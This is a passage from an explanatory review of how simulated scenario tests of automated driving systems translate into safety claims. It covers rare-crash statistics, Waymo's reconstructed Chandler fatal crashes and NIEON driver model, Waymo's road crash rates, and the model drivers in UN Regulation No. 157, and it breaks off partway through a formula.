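# Estimating the safety and performance of automated driving systems from simulated tests

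## What has to be decided between a simulated test and a safety claim

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver, at least under stated conditions. The term covers levels 3 to 5 on the engineering society SAE's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) gives examples for those levels that range from a traffic-jam chauffeur to a driverless taxi that can handle any conditions. The stated conditions make up the system's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which its makers designed it to drive. An ODD might be motorways in daylight or the streets of a single city.

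Developers test automated driving systems in very large numbers of simulated traffic situations because simulation is cheap, many computers can run it in parallel, and nobody gets hurt when the car crashes. It is harder to work out what conclusions the results justify.

In one simulated run, the system is driving at 110 km/h on a motorway when a car in the next lane, doing 80 km/h, moves in 10 metres ahead. At those speeds, the gap will close in 1.2 seconds. If the system brakes at once, a moderate deceleration of about 3.5 m/s² is enough to avoid contact; if it takes half a second to react, it needs about 6 m/s², which is hard braking. If it succeeds, the engineers have learned that one version of the software, in one simulator, with one set of parameters, did not crash. The company would like to say that "this system crashes less than a human driver", which is a claim about millions of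 kilometres of traffic. Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues (2020), in *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, call the verdict on one situation microscopic and the statement about traffic macroscopic, and they count the step from one to the other among the key challenges of scenario-based assessment.

The run just described is a concrete scenario, a test with a value for every parameter. It belongs to a logical scenario, which is a type of situation with ranges in place of values. An example is a cut-in at 5 to 40 metres by a car up to 50 km/h slower, while the system drives at 60 to 130 km/h. In steps of one metre and one kilometre per hour, this logical scenario contains about 130,000 concrete scenarios, even without varying the rain, the road surface or the traffic behind. Any set of tests is therefore a selection from the possible scenarios.

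### What is simulated and what is real

A test can be partly simulated. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) mapped 235 studies and divided a test into six components: the road and its conditions, the other road users, the sensing, the system's estimate of its own position, the vehicle's steering and braking, and the computer with its driving software. Each can be real or simulated. In software-in-the-loop testing, the real driving software runs in a simulated world. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical parts such as the control unit. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing uses a real car, which may brake on an empty track for a simulated one. These labels are loose, so two tests with the same label can differ in which components are real.

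The mix limits what a run can be evidence of. If the simulator gives the software the exact position of a car cutting in, the run tests the decision to brake but not whether the cameras would have detected the car in low sun. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with practitioners at nine companies, who judged simulators by purpose. In their view, a simulator that is good enough for testing planning and control may be useless for testing perception.

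Most of the tests that matter here are closed-loop simulations, in which the system's actions change what it meets next. If it brakes, for example, the gap to the car ahead grows and the next sensor reading is different. The other road users can either follow a recording of real traffic or react to the system. Recorded road users can't respond to what the system does, so if it brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded car behind may drive into it, though a real driver would have slowed down. Zhong and colleagues note that simulation from recorded data quickly becomes unrealistic once the car leaves its original path. Road users who react avoid this problem, but their behavior comes from a model of how people drive, so the result depends on that model too.

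### The quantity and the outcome

Turning simulated test results into a safety claim requires five decisions: what quantity to estimate, which outcome to count, how much weight to give each scenario, what to compare the estimate with, and how much to allow for the simulator's error.

Statisticians call the quantity to be estimated the estimand. It has to be more specific than "safety", for example "crashes per million kilometres for this software release on motorways in daylight". *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real driving; others use a rate per hour or per mile. The unit determines which data to collect and which assumptions the statistics rest on, for instance that the failure rate stays constant from mile to mile. The rate rarely stays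 constant across software updates, so the release belongs in the definition.

If a test counts crashes, a scraped bumper counts the same as a death. Counting injuries separates the two but requires another model to turn impact speed into harm. Near misses are far more common than crashes and so easier to measure. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) recommends counting less serious events where serious ones are too rare to measure, on the principle from workplace safety that minor accidents rise and fall with major ones. That principle is an assumption for an ADS, since a system that reacts very quickly might follow other vehicles closely and have many near misses but few crashes.

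Rule breaches and progress belong on the list as well, because a car can avoid crashes by not driving at all. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the release process of the robotaxi company Waymo, which sets target rates for improper stops, strandings and slowings in addition to predicting collisions.

Myers and Saigol fail a system for a single collision if everyone else was behaving reasonably. If another driver behaved unreasonably, even a good system may sometimes crash, so they give the run a severity score and judge the scores over many runs. Testers therefore have to decide whether a 10-metre cut-in at 80 km/h is reasonable before they can tell whether a single crash in that scenario fails the system.

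### Weighting the scenarios

Real drivers meet some situations daily and others once in a lifetime. How often a scenario occurs, per hour or per kilometre, is its exposure. The full description, a probability for every concrete scenario within the ODD, is the operational scenario distribution. With it, results from separate logical scenarios combine by the law of total probability, in the form that Zhao and colleagues give:

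$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Op_i \, \theta_i$$

θ is the probability of failure in a randomly encountered scenario, Op_i is the share of all scenarios that belong to logical scenario i, and θ_i is the probability of failure given scenario i. An invented example with three logical scenarios shows how much θ depends on the shares.

| Logical scenario | Share of all scenarios | Crash probability when it occurs | Crashes per million scenarios |
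|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car in lane | 97.9% | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |
| Cut-in | 2% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 |
| Stopped car behind a crest | 0.1% | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.8 |

The rarest situation accounts for most of the risk. A tester who ran each of the three situations equally often and simply averaged the results would report 170 crashes per million scenarios, more than two hundred times too many. If the crest occurred twice as often as assumed, the total would rise from 0.8 to 1.3 crashes per million scenarios without any change in the system. To get crashes per kilometre, the analyst still has to multiply by the number of scenarios the car meets in a kilometre.

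The tester needs to know the distribution of parameter values within each logical scenario, as well as each scenario's relative share. For example, if most real cut-ins happen at 30 metres and the tester spreads the runs evenly from 5 to 40 metres, the estimate of θ_i will be too high.

### The arithmetic of rare crashes

The simplest way to estimate θ is plain Monte Carlo, which draws concrete scenarios at random from the operational scenario distribution, runs them, and counts the crashes. With n runs and a true crash probability p, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1−p)/n). For small p, dividing this by p gives a relative standard error of about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of crashes. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 crashes. If the system crashes once in a million runs, that means 100 million runs.

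Riedmaier and colleagues estimate that a typical scenario lasts around ten seconds. At that length, testing one release on a hundred million scenarios takes about 32 years of simulated driving, or twelve days on a thousand computers running in real time. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and a system that is ten times safer takes ten times as many for the same relative precision.

Often there are no crashes at all. The estimated crash probability is then zero, which isn't credible, but the runs still give an upper bound. A system with crash probability p completes n independent runs without a crash with probability (1−p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. So n crash-free runs support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the crash probability is no higher than 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.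 Three million crash-free runs give a bound of one in a million. This test is demanding because a system whose true crash probability was exactly one in a million would pass it only about one time in twenty.

Myers and Saigol work through a case with a limit of one severe outcome in ten million runs. Ten million runs without a severe outcome are weak evidence that a system meets this limit, because a system exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of producing them. The rule of three requires thirty million. Two severe outcomes in ten million runs would not show that the system fails the limit either, because a system exactly at the limit has a 26% chance of two or more. (Myers and Saigol print 0.18, which is the chance of exactly two.) A regulator therefore has to decide whether to presume a system safe or unsafe until the data show otherwise. Presuming safety lets many questionable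 systems through, while presuming the opposite can hold back a very good system because it has not had enough runs.

All of this assumes that scenarios are drawn randomly and independently from the operational scenario distribution. Three million variations an engineer picked by hand give no such bound, however varied they look.

These numbers were first calculated for real roads, and they are the historical reason for turning to scenarios. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, they would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death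 rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the fleet were 20% safer than human drivers, it would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of detecting the difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. For a 5% improvement, the figure is 215 billion miles.

Deaths require the most test miles. For reported crashes of any kind, 1.6 million miles without one would be enough to show that the rate is no worse than the human rate, and a test fleet could drive that far. Kalra and Paddock also treated the human rate as a known constant, though it is an estimate and has changed over the years, so their figures are if anything too low. They concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving alone and would also need other methods, including simulation and scenario testing.

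Scenario testing saves effort by leaving out the long stretches of driving in which nothing happens. This changes the proportions in which situations appear, so a simple count of failures no longer gives a valid estimate of the failure rate on the road. Developers can correct for this by weighting the results, as importance sampling does for scenarios that they deliberately test more often than they occur. Many test campaigns never do this because their purpose is to find faults, which is worthwhile but doesn't produce a safety estimate. Zhao and colleagues recall a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults were of a kind that would each cause a failure once in 5,000 years of operation. A search for difficult scenarios could find dozens of faults like that, and fixing them all would hardly change the crash rate. The fraction of failed runs in such a search also can't be used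 to estimate how often the system would fail on the road.

### Safer than whom, and in which situation

One family of criteria judges the safety estimate in aggregate, by whether automated driving would do less total harm than human driving. This is usually called positive risk balance. An industry white paper quoted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes it as a lower remaining risk of taking part in traffic, including fewer crashes on average than an average human driver has.

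The safety claim depends on which human drivers the system is compared with. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that people typically state the criterion as a lower fatality rate, and argues for counting injuries too and for matching the comparison to the ODD. Motorways have fewer deaths per kilometre than other roads, so comparing a motorway-only system with a national average makes it look safer than it is. Excluding drunk and distracted drivers from the comparison makes the standard stricter still.

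A fleet that cut total deaths from 1,000 to 700 would have a positive risk balance even if deaths among cyclists rose from 50 to 100. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, therefore treat positive risk balance as one requirement among several. Others are that the system must not shift risk onto vulnerable people and must not drive in ways that would count as negligence in a human.

Event-level criteria start from the single situation instead. They are based on the absence of unreasonable risk, which the white paper defines as risk that is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". In the cut-in, the system meets this standard if it did what could fairly be expected of it there, whatever its record elsewhere. Absence of unreasonable risk is also used to define safety as a whole. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds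 the phrase in both UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, and the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, and reports that both use human driving as the baseline. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the UN rules for driverless systems adopted in June 2026 use the same standard and require manufacturers to argue in a safety case that their systems meet it.

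Favarò and colleagues, writing for Waymo, argue that there is no need to choose between aggregate and event-level measures, and they use both. They compare predicted collision rates per million miles, split by severity, with a human benchmark. Separately, they set minimum scores for groups of scenarios in which another road user starts a conflict, judging the system against a model of how a driver should respond. Using both tests seems right, since each catches failures that the other misses. But they leave the thresholds out of the paper, so an outsider cannot tell how strict either test is. They also state that nobody can yet combine all the sources of risk into one number, so the sum over logical scenarios covers only the risk that has been modeled.

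Another way to connect the two levels is to derive a limit for each type of scenario from an overall target. Myers and Saigol divide a tolerable hourly rate of severe outcomes by the number of times the scenario occurs per hour. If the tolerable rate is one severe outcome per ten million hours and there are two cut-ins an hour, one cut-in in twenty million may end in a severe outcome. But their limit applies to each type of scenario separately, so fifty types that each just passed would together produce fifty times the tolerable hourly rate. To cap the total, a regulator would have to divide a single hourly rate among all the types.

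None of this yields an agreed threshold. Song and colleagues found no single acceptance criterion across the nine companies they studied. Their interviewees combined requirements, coverage, mileage and comparisons with human drivers, and some fell back on engineering experience when the criteria were unclear.

### Allowing for the simulator's error

The remaining decision concerns the simulator. If its conditions are easier than reality, tests miss real failures, and if they are harder, tests produce failures that would not happen on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues call these problems false confidence and false alarms. More runs fix neither problem. If the simulated brakes grip better than the real ones, a hundred million runs will give a very precise estimate of the crash rate for a car with better brakes than the real car has. Measuring the error requires repeating simulated tests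 with real vehicles and comparing the results.

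## Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona

Human drivers have had many potentially fatal encounters, while a robotaxi company's own cars have had too few to learn from. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) simulated the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with Waymo's driving system in place of one of the people involved. The system, called the Waymo Driver, was already carrying passengers in parts of Chandler with nobody at the wheel.

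This method, called counterfactual simulation, re-runs a recorded or reconstructed event with a different driver in one of the vehicles. Waymo had already used it to find out whether its test cars would have hit anything if a human operator had not taken over from the software. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones in 6.1 million miles of driving in 2019, all with a low risk of injury. Those drives provided almost no information about deaths, so the Chandler study used crashes involving human drivers.

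### From police files to simulated crashes

Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. The researchers obtained usable files on 92 of them and excluded one because the road had since changed. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the other 91 from police reports, scene diagrams, photographs, witness statements and, where they existed, the cars' data recorders. Its engineers did not know who the client was or what the reconstructions were for. For each crash, they produced a single account of where everyone was, how fast they were going, and what the traffic lights showed.

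Using every fatal crash in one city largely solves the weighting problem, because each type of crash appears as often as it occurred there, though it yields a small sample. National crash databases are larger, but their mix of crashes is different. Chandler, for instance, has a larger share of crashes between crossing vehicles than the rest of the Phoenix area.

In each crash, the researchers called the road user who first did something unexpected the initiator. If a second party was involved and had to react, they called that party the responder. If a car turns left across oncoming traffic and an oncoming car hits it, the turning driver is normally the initiator. The label does not assign legal fault. Waymo's software can only replace the driver of an ordinary passenger vehicle, so pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, heavy vehicles and cars with trailers kept their original behavior. The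 researchers also excluded roles on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, where the driverless service did not operate, and roles that did not fit Waymo's map. That left 72 crashes and 91 roles to simulate, 52 as initiator and 39 as responder. When both drivers in a crash qualified, the researchers replaced them one at a time.

Replacing a human driver with the software changes the timing of the encounter. Suppose the original responder was doing 20 mph over the limit when another car ran a stop sign. The Waymo Driver keeps to the limit, so from the same starting point it would reach the junction after the other car had gone, leaving no conflict to test. The researchers worked out where the two paths crossed and moved the Waymo Driver's starting point so that, at its normal speed, it would collide with the other car if neither reacted. They started it far enough back that the other car was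 still out of sensor range, and let the software drive. The other car followed its reconstructed path without braking or swerving, even if the real driver had done so. This usually makes the test harder than the real situation, since people often brake or swerve before an impact.

The team ran each case five times, because the software and simulator vary between runs, and kept the worst result. No case had a crash in some runs but not others. When the time a light had changed from green to amber was unknown, they tried the possible times in half-second steps and again kept the worst result. Apart from these light changes, every run of a case used the same reconstruction, so if the engineers relied on the police file to put a car at 40 mph when it was doing 50, all five runs contain that mistake.

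### Turning an impact into an injury risk

When a crash still happened in simulation, the researchers estimated whether it was less harmful than the original. For a collision between vehicles, they used an impact model to calculate the direction of the force and each vehicle's change in velocity, known as delta-v. They needed both because a side impact injures people more than a frontal one with the same delta-v. An injury risk function, which is a curve fitted to records of past crashes, then converted these values into a probability of serious injury, defined as at least level 3 on the six-level Abbreviated Injury Scale. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, they used separate curves based on impact speed. They took the highest risk to anyone in the crash as its severity.

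The Waymo Driver avoided all 52 crashes as initiator. As responder, it avoided 32 of 39 (82%), reduced the severity of four (10%) and left three unchanged (8%). In the four crashes it made less severe, someone turned left across its path. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit it from behind, once while it waited at a red light, once as it pulled away on green, and once as it drove at a steady speed.

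| Other party turning left | Impact speed, original driver | Impact speed, Waymo Driver | Serious injury risk, original | Serious injury risk, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle, from the side | 43 mph | 35 mph | 48% | 37% |
| Car, oncoming | 51 mph | 29 mph | 29% | 12% |
| Car, oncoming | 39 mph | 13 mph | 11% | 0.7% |
| Car, oncoming | 42 mph | 24 mph | 29% | 13% |

Every original crash killed somebody, yet the formula gives one of them only an 11% risk of serious injury. The formula estimates the average risk for crashes at that speed and angle, while these crashes were included because they were fatal. Scanlon and colleagues point out that a victim's health before the crash can greatly affect whether they survive. The table therefore shows reductions in modeled risk for a typical person, not the number of lives saved.

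The perfect score as initiator is limited evidence of safety. The human initiators had run red lights, turned without a sufficient gap or drifted out of their lanes. The Waymo Driver stopped at the lights, waited for gaps and stayed in its lane, and never needed an emergency maneuver. This usefully confirms that it does not make those particular mistakes in those places, but software designed to obey traffic lights ought to pass. Even if the 52 cases were a random sample of such situations, by the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

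The responder results are more informative. In 20 of the 32 crashes it avoided, the Waymo Driver needed no urgent action, which the study defined as braking or turning with more than half the acceleration of gravity. The human drivers may have been inattentive and missed an easy chance to slow down, or the reconstructions may have been wrong. The police files rarely recorded the surrounding traffic, so most of the simulated roads were emptier than the real ones. For example, a van could have hidden a turning car from the original driver but be missing from the simulation, giving the Waymo Driver a clear view.

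### A model of an attentive driver

Doing better than the original drivers is a modest achievement if many of them were drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) gives this as the reason for a second comparison, with a computed driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"). Unlike any human driver, NIEON is always sober, alert and watching the danger. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested it on the Chandler crashes in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, which they circulated in 2022 and SAE published in April 2026.

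The most important part of the model is the time NIEON takes to respond. Simpler models, such as the one in the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, use a fixed reaction time. Real response times depend on how quickly a situation becomes dangerous, and it is often unclear when to start measuring them. For example, a driver who sees an oncoming car waiting to turn left begins by assuming that it will keep waiting, but the car then creeps forward and finally commits to the turn. NIEON models the response as a change of belief, in which surprising evidence accumulates until the driver gives up the first assumption and acts.

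Annotators follow written rules to mark when the surprising evidence in a scenario begins and when it is complete. The time between these two points is the ramp-up time. Waymo fitted a statistical model to crashes and near-crashes recorded in ordinary human driving, and uses it to predict the response time from the ramp-up time. The predicted response is later when a car edges out than when it swings abruptly across the road, because the ramp-up time is longer.

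Once NIEON responds, its deceleration increases at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², which it reaches after 0.28 seconds. It can also swerve while braking, within limits taken mostly from human near-crashes. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) calls it a pioneering reference model because it includes steering as well as braking.

Small differences in response time have large effects. At 45 mph, a car travels 10 metres in half a second. If one driver brakes just in time to stop short of a turning car, another who brakes equally hard but half a second later will hit it at about 29 mph.

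The Waymo Driver controls the car until the conflict begins, and NIEON then takes over at the same speed and position. This makes the comparison of their emergency responses fair, but NIEON's results also depend on how cautiously the Waymo Driver drove before the conflict. In one Chandler crash, the original driver was going slightly below the speed limit and the Waymo Driver was at the limit. NIEON, starting at the higher speed, had a higher injury risk than the original driver.

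The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a real crash from January 2026, in which a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old crossing mid-block in a Santa Monica school zone at about 8:30 in the morning. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child came out from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that model took over at the car's own speed, as NIEON does, the comparison covers only the braking and ignores the possibility that a careful driver passing a school at that hour would already have been going slower than 17 mph.

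### Twelve crashes prevented against ten

For the NIEON comparison, Scanlon and colleagues excluded the three rear-end crashes, which neither driver could have prevented, and the 20 that the Waymo Driver avoided without urgent action. In the remaining 16 conflicts, the Waymo Driver prevented 12 crashes and NIEON prevented 10. NIEON made five of the six crashes it didn't prevent less severe. The exception was the one in which it started at the higher speed.

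The researchers also compared total injury risk. They added up the highest probability of serious injury in each case, $r_i$, and calculated

$$\text{risk reduction} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i r_i^{\text{simulated}}}{\sum_i r_i^{\text{original}}}$$

The Waymo Driver reduced the total risk across the simulated crashes by 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%. Because these percentages are based on a total, the crashes that were most dangerous to begin with affect them more.

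A difference of two crashes in 16 is very weak evidence by itself. Both drivers faced the same conflicts, and NIEON failed to prevent the same four crashes as the Waymo Driver, plus two more, so their outcomes differed in only two cases. If the drivers were equally good, each of those cases would be equally likely to favor either one, and both cases would favor the same driver half the time. It would take six such cases, all in Waymo's favor, to bring that chance below 5%.

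Injury risk gives somewhat stronger evidence, because the Waymo Driver had the lower risk in all six cases where at least one of the two crashed. By the same coin-toss reasoning, that would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But in all six cases somebody turned left across the car's path, and the Waymo Driver's risk was lower mainly because it responded earlier, so the results are closer to one finding about left turns than to six independent findings.

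That finding also depends on NIEON's single estimate of response time for each case, although attentive people vary. In three of its six crashes, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before impact. In a real group of attentive drivers facing the same left turn, some would react in time and others would not, and a single response time can't show what share would have avoided the crash.

Simulator errors can also favor the Waymo Driver over NIEON. Simulated tires that grip too well would help both drivers, but simulated sensors that detect a turning car too early would help only the Waymo Driver, because NIEON's response time comes from human data. As a safety margin, the researchers gave every software module a delay that it exceeds only 5% of the time.

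### Extending the comparison to thousands of scenarios

Sixteen conflicts are too few to approve software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes in detail the much larger program Waymo uses for routine testing. This program also compares the system's collisions and serious injury risk with NIEON's, in situations where another road user starts the conflict and the system has to brake or swerve urgently.

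The scenarios come from records of human crashes, Waymo's own driving, and experts' knowledge of the places where the cars will operate. Most often, Waymo stages an event on a closed track, records it with the car's sensors and reproduces it in simulation. Engineers can then change the positions or speeds of the other road users to make an emergency more likely. They build a scenario entirely in software if it would be too dangerous or impractical to stage. After driving in San Francisco, for instance, the company added scenarios in which pedestrians break away from a crowd into the car's path. Waymo can test a new software release on thousands of these scenarios in a few hours.

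Waymo reported that its system consistently performed comparably to NIEON or better, both for collisions in general and for those that could cause serious injury. Using thousands of scenarios avoids the problem of small samples, and staged events provide better data than police files. But engineers choose and adjust the scenarios to produce emergencies, so the results support a claim about how well the system responds to a broad set of emergencies compared with one model driver, but not an estimate of its crash rate.

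### Crashes that humans had, and crashes that they did not

The 2021 study estimates the share of Chandler's fatal human-driven crashes that the Waymo Driver would have avoided in the same situations. This share is not a crash rate, because the alignment procedure always puts the car on a collision course, no matter how rarely the system would get onto one by itself.

The method also selects only situations that humans handled badly. Suppose that human drivers meet 10,000 cars turning left in front of them and crash into ten. A simulation of those ten crashes might show that the system avoids eight. If the system also crashed in nine of the 9,990 encounters that people got through safely, it would crash 11 times in total, once more than the humans, but the study's result would still be that it prevented 80% of crashes. Nothing suggests that the Waymo Driver behaves like this, but simulating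 only human crashes could not show whether it does.

Scanlon and colleagues write that the results "should not be viewed as a comprehensive safety impact estimate". An automated system may fail in ways that people do not, and other drivers may misread its intentions or behave differently around it. They also acknowledge that they simulated only one version of each crash, with sensors that always performed at an average level. The system only narrowly avoided some crashes, so a small change in speed or position could have reversed the result. For failures that the system might cause itself, they refer to Waymo's other methods, which include hazard analysis, billions of simulated miles and a gradual rollout with trained operators.

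### The road record

The forecast can now be compared with Waymo's actual driving. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crash rate, regardless of fault, with the rate of police-reported crashes for human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas. It adjusts the human rate to reflect the neighborhoods where its cars drive most.

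| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo shows its intervals as error bars on a graph. The table's counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions, and the table's intervals are exact Poisson limits on those counts. These limits treat the human benchmark as known, so they account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. For example, Waymo raises the human rate for any injury because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

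Earlier and independent analyses also found lower overall crash rates for Waymo than for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on crash types, cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall, but a higher rate than human drivers had in Austin.

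The road data are good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver in the same places, but much weaker evidence that the Chandler simulations were accurate. The figure of 82% appears in both by coincidence. In the simulations, it is the share of 39 responder roles in which the system avoided a fatal crash, while on the road it is the reduction in the rate of all injury crashes, including any that the system caused. The simulations also used software from February 2021, whereas the road miles come from many later releases, mostly in other cities.

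Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles on the road to test for a difference in fatal crashes, the outcome that the simulations were about, and points readers to the Chandler study instead. It also has no road benchmark for NIEON, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that alert state.

A faulty simulator, such as one whose sensors could detect objects through parked trucks, could also easily have predicted correctly that the system would do better than humans. The pattern by type of crash is a slightly harder test. On the road, injury crashes fell by 96% at intersections and 97% among single-vehicle crashes, but only 48% among front-to-rear crashes. That fits the simulations, in which the system stayed in its lane and obeyed traffic lights but could not stop others from hitting it from behind. But anyone who knew that the car stays in its lane and obeys traffic lights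 could have predicted much the same pattern without a simulator.

To check the simulations properly, Waymo could simulate conflicts its cars have met on the road, using the same software release, and compare when the simulated and real cars braked and how fast they were going at impact. In the Santa Monica case, for instance, the simulated car should slow from 17 mph to under 6 mph, as the real car did. Scanlon and colleagues report that Waymo checked its simulated sensors against recordings from real ones, but do not compare simulated and real braking or impact speeds.

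## The model drivers in UN Regulation No. 157

Waymo built NIEON for its own use, but model drivers are also part of the law for automated lane keeping on motorways. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving these systems, and its third annex describes two simulated human drivers in enough detail to program them.

An automated lane keeping system is a level 3 system that steers, accelerates and brakes for long periods while a person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over on request. It may operate only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations (2020) treaty record, and at first limited these systems to 60 km/h. A version in force since January 2023 allows speeds up to 130 km/h.

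### Which crashes count against the system

An active system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision is preventable if a "competent and careful" human driver could have avoided it. The annex applies this standard to three situations: a cut-in, sudden braking by the car ahead, and a cut-out, in which the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle.

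To set the pass criterion for one of these situations, the tester fixes the speeds, the gap and the other parameters, then simulates the situation with a model driver controlling the vehicle. If the model driver avoids a crash, the automated system must avoid it too. If the model driver crashes, the situation counts as unpreventable, and the system does not fail for crashing. The annex notes that a system may be able to prevent some crashes that are unpreventable by human standards, and a general clause requires the system to avoid any collision it safely can.

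The models have less legal force than this procedure suggests. For a simple cut-in, the main text of the regulation has a binding formula of its own. It applies if the other car keeps to a constant, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The system must then avoid a collision whenever

$$TTC > \frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

TTC is the time to collision in seconds when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. It equals the gap divided by the speed difference v_rel (in metres per second). The formula describes a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds.

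For situations that the binding paragraphs do not cover, the model drivers "may be taken as guidance". Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, objects that the meaning of "guidance" is unclear. Developers could treat the models as the target and conclude that any system that outperforms them is good enough.

### The reaction-time model

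The regulation calls this driver "performance model 1". It ignores a car in the next lane until the car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of that lane, the distance the annex allows for normal wandering. It then takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. It brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.

The model driver's deceleration builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². Once the two cars are fully in line, it brakes at 0.85 g, or 8.3 m/s². Both values are for a dry road with good grip. The model driver never steers to avoid a crash.

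In a cut-out, the same 0.375 metres and 0.4 seconds apply to the car leaving the lane, and the danger threshold is a following time of 2 seconds. When the car ahead brakes, the 0.4 seconds begin once its deceleration exceeds 5 m/s². According to the annex, at speeds up to 60 km/h and a following time of 2 seconds, the model driver can avoid every stopped vehicle that a cut-out reveals and can avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes at up to 1 g, so collisions in all of these situations are preventable.

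### The fuzzy safety model

"Performance model 2" represents a driver who anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. It comes from *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a 2022 paper by Mattas and colleagues, where it is called the Fuzzy Safety Model. "Fuzzy" refers to fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this gap is dangerous" can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1.

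In a cut-in, the model first checks whether the two paths are going to cross. The other car has to be ahead, slower, and moving toward the model driver's lane. It also has to be due to close the sideways distance before the model driver could get completely past it:

$$\frac{d_{lat}}{u_{lat}} < \frac{d_{lon} + L_1 + L_2}{u_1 - u_2} + 0.1$$

Here d_lat and d_lon are the sideways and lengthwise distances between the cars, u_lat is the other car's sideways speed, L₁ and L₂ are the cars' lengths, and u₁ and u₂ are the forward speeds of the model driver and the other car.

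If the paths cross, the model grades the danger in two ways. The proactive grade supposes that the other car might brake to a standstill at 7 m/s². It compares the gap, less a 2-metre margin, with two distances:

$$d_{safe} = 0.75\,u_1 + \frac{u_1^2}{2 \times 4} - \frac{u_2^2}{2 \times 7} + 2$$

$$d_{unsafe} = 0.75\,u_1 + \frac{u_1^2}{2 \times 6} - \frac{u_2^2}{2 \times 7}$$

The 0.75 is the reaction time in seconds, 4 m/s² is comfortable braking, and 6 m/s² is the model's maximum braking. The grade is 0 above the safe distance and 1 below the unsafe distance, and it varies linearly between the two.

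The critical grade supposes that the other car holds its speed, and measures whether the model driver can slow to that speed before contact. The model projects its own speed to the end of the reaction time, $u_{next} = u_1 + 0.75\,a$, where a is its present acceleration (counted as no lower than −4 m/s²). It then calculates the distance needed at braking level b:
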